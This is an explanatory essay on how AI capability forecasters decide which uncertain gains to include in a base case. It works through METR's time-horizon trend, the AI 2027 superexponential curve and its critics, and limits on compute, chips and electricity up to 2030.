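# How AI forecasters decide which uncertain capability gains to include in a base case

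## Base cases and the gains they may include

AI capability forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first be able to do a given task, such as all the programming at a company that builds AI. Governments want these estimates to plan regulation and security, companies to plan investment, and researchers to decide which risks to study first. The methods include surveys of experts, prediction markets, models of growing computing power, and extrapolation, in which a forecaster extends the past trend in a score. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. (They disclose that language models did the primary drafting, under human direction and review.) They find that the field is young and has few independent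 models, and that nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI because it has not arrived.

AI progress has come from several sources, and nobody knows which of them will continue, speed up or stop. A forecaster making a base case, or central forecast, therefore has to decide whether to include continued growth in chip purchases, better ways to train models, and AI systems doing AI research themselves. A note by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives an example of how much such choices can matter. In the AI Futures forecasting model, one parameter on which there is little data can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder (an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project) anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

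### What a base case is

A base case is the central projection a forecaster presents, together with the assumptions it rests on. For example, the prediction "AI systems will do month-long programming tasks by 2029" becomes a base case once the forecaster adds assumptions, such as that spending on chips keeps growing at its present rate and that nobody finds a radically better training method.

Several different numbers can serve as the base case in a forecast. One is the median arrival date, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* as the time at which there is a 50% chance that a milestone has already been reached. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures model, and they distinguish the median from the date a model gives when every parameter is set to its own median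 value. That date is sometimes far from the median of many simulation runs in which the parameters vary, as an example with five gains explains below. Both dates are model outputs. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final judgement, after adjusting the output for what the model leaves out.

The mean is the average of all possible arrival dates, weighted by probability. It is an awkward choice because a few very late dates pull it later, and it does not exist if there is any chance that the milestone never comes. The mode, or most likely outcome, is the year with the highest probability, even if that probability is only about 15%.

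Forecast dates for AI milestones usually have a longer tail on the late side, because a milestone can slip by decades but can hardly arrive before today. This skew makes the median, mean and mode differ. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of AI agents on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found a longer late tail in every case. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, their best guess for matching human experts was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval extends about sixteen months before the best guess and more than six years after it. The choice among median, mean and mode can therefore shift a headline date by years, and it has caused public confusion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complain that some newspapers compared their group's old most likely year with a new median.

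In a conditional forecast, the forecaster predicts what will happen if some condition holds. For example, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update gave dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". A reader who expects governments to slow AI development can accept those dates and still expect a later arrival. Every base case is also conditional on something, but roughly speaking, the forecaster believes the assumptions of a base case and may think the condition in a conditional forecast is unlikely.

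An illustrative scenario is a single story told in enough detail for a reader to think it through. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the writers tried to base the main points on what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as an AI's exact goals. A reader can fairly treat only the main points as a forecast.

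Even if a forecaster chooses the most likely outcome for each main point, the resulting scenario may not be the most likely one overall. Suppose three steps happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A forecaster who picks the more likely duration for each step will predict a total of three years, which has a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The most likely total is five years, which has a 43% chance and occurs when exactly one step is slow.

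### Four kinds of gain, and the units for them

An uncertain gain is a possible future improvement in AI capability whose arrival or size is still uncertain when the forecaster writes. Forecasters need a unit of capability to say how much a gain adds, and recent forecasts often use the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

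A model with a time horizon of almost five hours usually finishes the tasks it can solve much faster than a person would, so the figure does not mean that it works alone for that long. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and when METR applied the same method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecast in time horizons therefore applies only to tasks like those in the test.

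The doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. METR gives six to seven months for the long-run trend in time horizons. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The most obvious gain is in compute, which grows as companies run more chips for longer on a larger supply of electricity. Better algorithms and new training methods produce better results with the same chips. Forecasters often combine the two into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a company uses four times the compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

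Tools and elicitation can change how well a model performs after its training. An agent scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, scaffolds and settings to get the model's best performance. A forecaster has to decide which level of effort the forecast refers to, because the same model can score modestly with a simple scaffold and highly with a good one.

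AI-assisted research raises capabilities indirectly, by helping people find better algorithms and run experiments sooner. The usual measure is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI assistance than without it. At a speed-up of 2, a year's worth of research takes six months. AI-assisted research is probably the hardest gain to place in a forecast, because it changes the rate at which other gains arrive, and a strong enough speed-up would itself produce superexponential growth.

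### Four treatments of an uncertain gain

A forecaster can leave the gain out. Pimpale and colleagues did so with inference scaling, the practice of letting a model use more computing power while it answers. Almost all their data came from models from before that practice spread, and they warn that their forecast "might thus be too conservative". (The word "conservative" means erring on a stated side, and the side needs stating. Here it means towards lower capability. A security planner who wants to be conservative will usually err towards higher capability.)

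A forecaster can include the gain in full and treat it as certain. Forecasters do this when they extend a trend in computing power to 2030 without lowering the projection to account for the chance that the trend breaks.

A forecaster can also weight the gain by its probability, so that a gain with a 40% chance contributes part of its full effect. The AI Futures Project similarly weights methods instead of gains. Each author assigns weights to three ways of estimating when the automated coder arrives, and the model combines them.

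Forecasters can also give an uncertain gain its own scenario, beside the base case. Pimpale and colleagues did this for elicitation. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, they published two forecasts for January 2026: 54% success with a simple scaffold and little effort, and 87% with the best scaffolds available. Blending these into one number would have hidden that most of the difference came from what people do with the models. A separate scenario can also be a no-gain scenario, a projection that sets one named gain, or every new gain, to zero.

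How a forecaster treats an uncertain gain can change the forecast a lot, as an invented example shows. A target is four doublings of the time horizon away, and the horizon doubles every 6 months, so the target is 24 months off. A new training method has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it cuts the doubling time to 3 months from the start, and the target is 12 months off.

| What the forecaster does with the gain | Arithmetic | Months to the target |
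|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| Includes it in full | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Averages the two dates | 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 12 | 19.2 |
| Averages the two growth rates | 4 doublings ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4) doublings a year | about 17.1 |
| Reports the median date | 60% probability on the later date | 24 |

So there is more than one way to weight by probability, and the results differ. With the same probabilities, averaging the dates gives 19.2 months and averaging the growth rates gives 17.1. Averaging the growth rates gives an earlier date because time to the target is distance divided by speed, so each extra doubling per year saves fewer months than the one before it. A forecaster who averaged the time horizon itself, month by month, until the average crossed the target would get just under 15 months, because the time horizon in the fast case soon becomes much longer than in the slow one.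 Each figure is a valid answer to a different question, and readers can't tell which question a forecast answers if it says only that it "accounts for" the new method.

The 19.2-month figure also matches neither possible outcome in this example, since the target arrives at either 12 or 24 months. A reader who prepares for month 19 will be about seven months late or five months early. This is the best argument for separate scenarios when a gain is large and close to all-or-nothing.

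The median stays at 24 months whether the new method has a 5% or a 45% chance of working, then jumps to 12 once the probability passes 50%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 49% and 51% nearly agree, but their medians are a year apart. Real forecasts are smoother because the size and timing of a gain also vary. If the new method works but arrives only after a year, two doublings are already done and the other two take six months, so the target is reached at month 18. A model that draws sizes and arrival times at random also produces results between 12 and 24 months. Even so, a median may change very little when the forecaster includes a gain they consider quite likely.

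### Tests for letting a gain in

#### Is it already in the historical trend?

The first step is to identify which gains a trend line already includes, because a mistake here affects every later step. A trend line reflects whatever drove past progress. Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date as an input to their forecasts, guessing that it is a good joint measure of better algorithms and growing training compute. The date helps predict capability because both kinds of gain accumulated over time. A forecaster who extends a trend over time therefore already assumes that both will continue at about their past pace. By contrast, Pimpale and colleagues point out that a forecast based only on compute within one model family comes out too low, because it misses the algorithmic advances between families.

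Double counting means adding a gain to a trend that already contains it. Suppose the time horizon has doubled twice a year, with one doubling coming from compute and the other from algorithms. A forecaster extends the trend at two doublings a year and then, impressed by the record of algorithmic progress, adds another doubling a year for algorithms. The forecast now reaches four doublings in 16 months instead of 24, and the eight-month difference comes entirely from double counting. Adding a gain for algorithms would be justified only if algorithmic progress exceeded its old rate.

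Whether a base case should include gains from AI-assisted research is contentious. More automation could speed up progress, but Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that it may be needed just to maintain the existing pace, if progress gets harder as the field advances. Recent data presumably already reflect some of AI's help, so a forecaster can add only the further increase in that help, minus whatever is needed to hold the trend steady. Both amounts are hard to observe from outside the companies.

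#### Has anybody measured its size?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency highly uncertain, because there is little data on improvements in how models are trained, run and designed. According to the report, if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, so even the optimistic projection spans a factor of ten.

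A gain can belong in the base case even if it has not been measured well. Leaving it out sets its size to zero, which is also a guess, and a bad one for a gain that has appeared year after year. Poor measurement is a reason for a wide range. It counts against inclusion mainly where nobody has observed the gain and its supposed size comes from theory. One example is the parameter that shifts the forecast arrival of the automated coder between 2028 and 2050. This parameter governs how sharply future growth in time horizons departs from a steady exponential. According to METR's note, there is a good argument for some departure but little data on how much.

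#### Can its inputs be supplied?

A gain that fits the historical trend may still stop if the inputs behind it run short. Training compute has grown because companies bought more chips and found the electricity for them, so a forecaster who extends the trend has to ask whether that can continue. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* summarises a study of this question by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, commissioned by the AI developer Google DeepMind. Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030, worked out what inputs they would require, and found that each potential bottleneck could likely be overcome. The finding supports including continued compute growth in a base case up to 2030. It does not support extending that growth to later years, or show that anyone will pay for the inputs.

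#### How likely is it?

When a capability gain has no past rate to extend, the forecaster can only judge how probable it is. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought it unlikely that AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He concluded that most of the ways to reach full automation of AI research before that date involved a fairly large breakthrough that breaks the trend. His evidence is now more than a year old, but his method is still instructive. He leaves the breakthrough out of his central forecast but keeps its probability, which makes up most of the forecast's early tail. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation alone cannot do this, because it assumes continuity and so cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

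#### Which error would cost the reader more?

Suppose failing to prepare for an early arrival would harm a reader five times as much as preparing for one that does not come. Preparing is then the better choice whenever the probability of early arrival exceeds one in six, or about 17%. In the invented example, the chance of the 12-month date is 40%, so this reader should prepare for 12 months even though the median is 24.

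Sarma and colleagues consider the arguments for and against such reasoning. For dangerous capabilities, they think security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building test facilities too soon. Workforce measures can wait for observed effects on jobs, provided that the means to respond are already in place. But they warn that arguing that one error is much worse than the other can justify almost any amount of precaution. The harms of preparing too much, such as research that never happens, are easy to undervalue because they are spread out and hard to count.

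It seems better to let the potential harm from an error decide which gains get their own scenario, and to base the central estimate only on the evidence. The same error would harm a security agency and a training college to different degrees. If a forecaster publishes an earlier central date as a precaution for the agency, the college can no longer recover the plain estimate. The counterargument is that many readers will remember only one number whatever the forecaster publishes, and a headline estimate of 24 months would badly mislead the agency.

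### Why rejecting gains one by one misleads

All these tests apply to a single gain, which can mislead a forecaster who has several to consider. Suppose a forecaster lists five possible gains, independent of each other, each with a 30% chance of arriving. Because each will probably fail, the forecaster judges each too speculative for a base case and ends up with a projection that contains none of them.

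The chance that all five gains fail to arrive is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 83%. Although it was reasonable to reject each gain individually, the forecaster should consider the resulting base case quite unlikely. A base case that included all five would be far less likely still, at about 0.2%. The most likely number of arrivals is one, but this is awkward to write down as an assumption because nobody can say which one it will be.

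The same example explains why running a model with every parameter at its median can give a different result from the model's own median. Suppose a target is 24 months away and each gain that arrives brings it forward by 3 months. The median outcome for each gain is that it does not arrive, so the run with median parameters gives 24 months. Over many random runs, however, at least one gain arrives in 83% of them and at least two arrive in 47%, so the median is 21 months. A forecaster can account for this by including an allowance for "some gain from this list" in the base case, without predicting which one will arrive.

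The 83% figure assumes that the five gains are independent, which is a strong assumption. If they all depend on the same supply of chips or the same few research teams, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the chance that at least one arrives falls back to 30%. The figure also doesn't account for the size of the gains, so a forecaster could raise it by adding trivial ones to the list.

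The arithmetic is the same for obstacles. If five independent obstacles, such as an electricity shortage, a training data shortage or a new law, each have a 30% chance of occurring, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Dismissing each one as improbable biases the forecast towards higher capability, just as rejecting every gain biases it towards lower capability. If a base case leaves out five such gains and five such obstacles, the chance that none of the ten occurs is about 3%. The two omissions may roughly cancel out in the forecast date, but only if the gains and obstacles have effects of similar size, which the forecaster has to check.

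Adding these gains to the historical trend risks double counting, because the trend already reflects past gains and obstacles, even though people mostly hadn't predicted which ones would occur. If one or two gains of this size arrived in every earlier two-year period, one or two more in the next would only continue the trend. In that case, the 83% is a reason to trust the trend. To justify a steeper one, the forecaster would have to show that the current list of possible gains is longer or stronger than the lists earlier forecasters could have made.

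## Choosing the period and shape of the trend

A trend line already includes past gains, so the choice of years to fit determines which gains a forecaster assumes will continue. A line fitted from 2019 onwards averages over years of larger training runs, better training methods and, near the end, a new emphasis on training models to act as agents. Agent training has far more weight in a line that starts in 2024. For METR's time horizons, the choice of period can move a forecast by more than a year.

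### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method. They assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. Paid professionals attempted most of them, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. For a minority of tasks, researchers estimated the length. METR then ran each AI model about eight times per task and fitted this curve:

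P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives each model its own h and β. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

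Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

Forecasters trust the slope of the time-horizon trend more than any single model's horizon. If the chosen tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon comes out too low, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope much. The slope also matters more for a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the month-long horizon would arrive 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would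 arrive 4.8 years later.

### The same data fitted over three periods

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new doubling-time estimates for three periods, based on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table applies each doubling time to the increase from 12 hours to 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings. Twelve hours is roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

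| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Days from 12 to 167 hours | Arrival, counted from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 | January 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 409 days apart, although all three rows use the same test and the same starting point.

These fits predate METR's March 2026 correction to its measurements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that follows METR's data, gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file for 26 models up to April 2026, also reports about 129 days since 2023, and about 188 days for all years. At those rates, a 12-hour horizon would take 490 or 714 days to grow to a month, so the correction and the newer models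 made little difference here.

The table also assumes that each projection starts at the latest model instead of on the fitted line. By 2025 the best models were above the long-run line. A forecaster who thinks the recent speed-up was temporary might expect growth slower than one doubling every 196 days until progress returns to that line. If the 12-hour model is one doubling above the line, the long-run projection moves from 746 days to about 943.

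No period is clearly the right one. Kwa and colleagues first fitted only models from 2023 and 2024, and the error bars were very wide. When they restricted the fit to 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. They decided that such an extrapolation would not be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. The longer record steadied the estimate, but its early part depends on tasks that take a few seconds, such as picking out a file by its name. AI 2027 gives those early points less weight for this reason, and questions whether a two-second horizon for GPT-3 means much.

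Trends fitted to short periods are also sensitive to which tasks are in the test. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Starting from the same 12-hour horizon, a forecast based on the new tasks reaches a month-long horizon about 131 days sooner. METR considers the new set an improvement, but says it probably reflects a slightly different underlying trend.

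### What explains the speed-up since 2024

The choice between 196 and 89 days depends largely on why time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest the cause may be what they call agency training. Companies began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, to train models to carry out long series of actions.

The faster recent growth may be a lasting new rate. Kwa and colleagues point out that this kind of training may use computing power more efficiently than initial training, at least for lengthening time horizons, and that companies are likely to keep working on it. They conclude that it is more likely to raise the growth rate above the 2019–2024 trend than to leave it unchanged. A forecaster who agrees should weight the recent years heavily.

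But the same researchers say the gain could be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once companies have made the easy improvements. A limit on computing power could produce this pattern. If a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount quickly by moving chips over from other training. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, there is little left to move, and it can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of compute. The speed-up would then last for a few years, and a forecaster who extended the 89-day rate to 2030 would be wrongly assuming that the company could keep moving chips over indefinitely.

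The third reading is that growth has become superexponential. When OpenAI's next models scored above the old trend in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that the result seemed consistent with AI 2027's superexponential prediction, though it was "still way too early to call". He and his co-authors later agreed that the speed-up is weak evidence for a continuing acceleration. It mainly shows that doublings have been fast lately. They base their case for superexponential growth on arguments about what long tasks require.

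Individual results can't settle the matter, as GPT-5 shows. It had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, against 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Counted from Sonnet's release in late February, that is a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the old trend. Counted from the start of April, when the AI 2027 forecast began with the same 15 minutes, it is a little over five months. (The authors put the second figure at about four, apparently because they counted the interval a month short.)

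METR's test is running out of tasks hard enough to show which of the three readings is right. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One year after a 12-hour model, the horizon would be about 43 hours if it doubles every 196 days and about 209 hours if it doubles every 89 days, both far beyond what the current tasks can measure. Until METR has longer tasks, publishing a slow and a fast scenario seems more honest than picking one period and reporting only its statistical error.

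### How the AI 2027 curve reaches infinity

METR fits an exponential curve, which explained at least 96% of the variation with only two parameters. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but both fitted poorly. They rejected more flexible curves because they had just 12 frontier models and expected to overfit. They expected the trend to change, and discussed possible causes without modelling them. Their central estimate for a month-long horizon was mid-2029, or as early as the start of 2027 on the 2024–2025 trend. They attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between test tasks and real work, but the published interval includes neither.

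The AI 2027 authors put a change in the trend into the model itself. One of their two methods extends the 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic set that threshold at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland at 10 years. They gave roughly 40 to 45% probability to a superexponential curve that starts at 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings is

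4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months and never exceeds it, however many doublings there are. In general, the limit is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, here 4.5 / 0.1.

| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if each takes 4.5 |
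|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 256 hours (about 1.5 working months) | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | about 131 working years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 43.1 | 135 |

At month 45, when the superexponential curve becomes infinite, an exponential with the same first doubling has only just reached Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months. (The full model also adds research speed-ups from AI, which make even its "exponential" case faster than exponential over time.)

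Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and 6.58 is −ln 2 / ln 0.9. At t = 45 the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. H₀ only multiplies the result, so the date of infinity is the same for any starting horizon above zero.

The best-known criticism of the curve centres on this property. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal points out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A Reddit user had run the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival of the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Under an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months, lowering the starting horizon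 from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would add almost 36 doublings, or more than 13 years.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If the doubling from 15 to 30 minutes takes 4.5 months, the doubling from 7.5 to 15 minutes should have taken 5 months. A forecast that starts at 7.5 minutes then reaches infinity after 5 / 0.1 = 50 months, five months later than before. By the same rule, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds would need more than 160 years to reach infinity.

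That answers the nanosecond example well. It also means the starting horizon and the first doubling time are not independent inputs. When METR revises its estimate of a model's current horizon, as it did in January 2026, a forecaster who uses this curve has to reconsider the doubling time too.

### The arguments for superexponential growth

The authors gave four reasons for the curve in April 2025, and titotal disputed all of them.

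One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after training it, while xAI released Grok 3 about a month after its initial training ended. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The release dates are only 18 months apart, so progress looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

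Another reason the forecasters gave was that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. They thought the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller for people than the step from one day to two. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each span is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess matches a 10% reduction per doubling. But titotal doubted the guess. An amateur with tutorials can often finish a one-week job, while a one-year job may need someone with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. He wanted the forecasters to measure difficulty somehow before they built a curve on it.

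In a later, more detailed reply, Lifland argued that long tasks depend heavily on planning, dividing work into parts and noticing mistakes, skills that a worker uses repeatedly within the same project. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less well between tasks. An AI that gets better at planning should therefore improve on many long tasks at once. This is plausible, but no measurements support it yet, and titotal's point about scarce examples could outweigh it.

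Lifland also tested the curve against his intuition by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers would imply. By those estimates, the curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He expects the acceleration to become substantial only once tasks take weeks to months. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was similarly simple, but for the group's next model he chose a milder reduction of about 8% per doubling, measured in effective compute instead of months.

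His estimate bears on another of titotal's complaints. Lifland's May 2025 update let superexponential growth begin only after the horizon passed a randomly chosen length, and titotal saw no justification for the delay. If planning skills start to dominate at a certain task length, there is at least some reason for the delay.

The authors' third reason was the recent speed-up. According to titotal, this only weakly supports their particular curve, because infinitely many curves grow faster than exponentially, and a one-off change to a faster exponential would look the same so far. The authors accepted this, but added that the data are not strong evidence against superexponential growth either.

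The argument from infinite horizons is the most important because only it supports a curve that reaches an infinite value. If an AI can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its success rate stays at or above 80% at every task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that the long-term trend will be faster than exponential if such systems ever arrive. The AI 2027 authors were more hesitant at first. An AI could be better than people at every task length but, like people, still succeed less often on longer tasks, and its horizon would then stay finite.

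titotal thought an infinite horizon made no sense because, read literally, it describes a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. At first he thought even a thousand-year horizon would amount to superintelligence, but he softened this after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand years of combined human work. The forecasters he was criticizing replied that he was treating the horizon as a measure of absolute difficulty. METR defines it relative to people, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI match people on everything they can do, and many tasks could remain beyond both.

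Under this definition, the authors are right that growth must exceed an exponential at some point before such an AI arrives, but their argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Time horizons could follow METR's exponential for years and then rise steeply just before the AI arrives. The authors consider such a late jump conceivable but think an earlier, gradual acceleration is more likely.

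They also sketch a version of the argument for an AI whose horizon is very long but finite. At one doubling every 131 days, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would need almost ten years to reach a horizon of a million working years. If superintelligence with such a horizon arrives sooner, horizons must have grown faster than this exponential trend. This version takes the arrival date of superintelligence from another forecast, so it isn't independent evidence for an early date.

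The end of the curve is also hard to explain in practical terms. With the original parameters, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. A company's chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model includes the help of AI researchers separately. The forecast uses the curve only up to the superhuman coder, which is a fair defence, but with Lifland's threshold of 10 years, that range still includes a good part of the steep section.

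### What the authors corrected

One of titotal's objections was that the model's median superexponential curve, when run backwards, badly missed METR's earlier measurements. The authors traced much of the mismatch to a programming error in how research speed-ups grew over time. Fixing it moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder about nine months later and brought the superexponential curve much closer to the old data. The exponential curve fitted the earliest points worse. The authors called the improved fit partly luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

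The original model also treated the 10% reduction as exactly known, although the date when the trend reaches infinity depends directly on it. At 5% the trend would get there in 90 months, and at 15% in 30. Lifland's May 2025 update gave the reduction a range. It also included corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

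A widely shared AI 2027 graph also showed a curve that did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The authors later found that, because of a coding error, the curve did not match the caption either. They apologised and published a revised graph. They added that the model's central path was lower in 2025 than the curve they had drawn, so the new results would have looked like stronger support if they had plotted that path instead.

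They kept the superexponential curve, and by late 2025 they thought they should have given it more than 45% probability, even though their new model predicted later dates overall.

### Different curves through the same points

The arguments leave the strength of the acceleration open, and the data can't settle it either. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's measurements and found a negligible difference in fit. In the first, the AI 2027 type of curve without research speed-ups, each doubling was 8.4% shorter than the last, and the horizon reached infinity before 2030. The second gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

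He then drew six curves and explained why each might be right, but endorsed none of them. The dates show when the 80% horizon passes Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

| What the forecaster assumes | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 curve with research speed-ups, before the corrections | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
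| The 2024–2025 rate continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The shape of the trend matters more when the target is further away. Starting from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of 131 days, the horizon reaches a working month in 497 days if the doubling time stays constant, and in 431 days if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. That is 13% sooner, a much smaller difference than the one between the 2019 and 2024 fits. Reaching ten working years takes 1,400 days with a constant doubling time and 885 days with the same acceleration, which is 37% sooner. A forecaster interested in month-long tasks can therefore keep a plain exponential as the base case and lose little, provided they show more than one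 fitting period. For a target like Lifland's, the choice of curve needs its own scenario, because it moves the date by almost a year and a half and no measurement yet supports one curve over another.

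## Whether computing power keeps growing

A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend to 2030 assumes, often without saying so, that AI companies will keep adding compute as fast as they have so far. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. METR's data include no period of slow compute growth, so they can't show how one would affect time horizons.

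Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely because a company can't wait many years for a model to finish training. Epoch AI estimates that each year's runs used about 1.7 times as many chips as the previous year's, with each chip about 1.4 times as fast, and lasted 1.5 times as long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a projection in which runs stop lengthening once they last a year. Growth then falls from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, probably around March 2029 (90% interval February 2028 to November 2030).

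### Limits on money, chips, electricity and data

Epoch AI thinks training compute can keep growing on its current trend to 2030. A company would then train that year's largest model with about 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, on a cluster of chips costing some $200 billion. Epoch AI considers that investment plausible because AI companies' revenue was tripling every year. High-quality human text will become scarce, but Epoch AI expects images, other media and machine-generated data to fill the gap. It thinks the most likely causes of a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power. Heavy automation of research could instead push growth above the trend.

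Electricity looks like the hardest input to supply at a single site. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 needs 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. All the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Companies may avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites. Meanwhile, the record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

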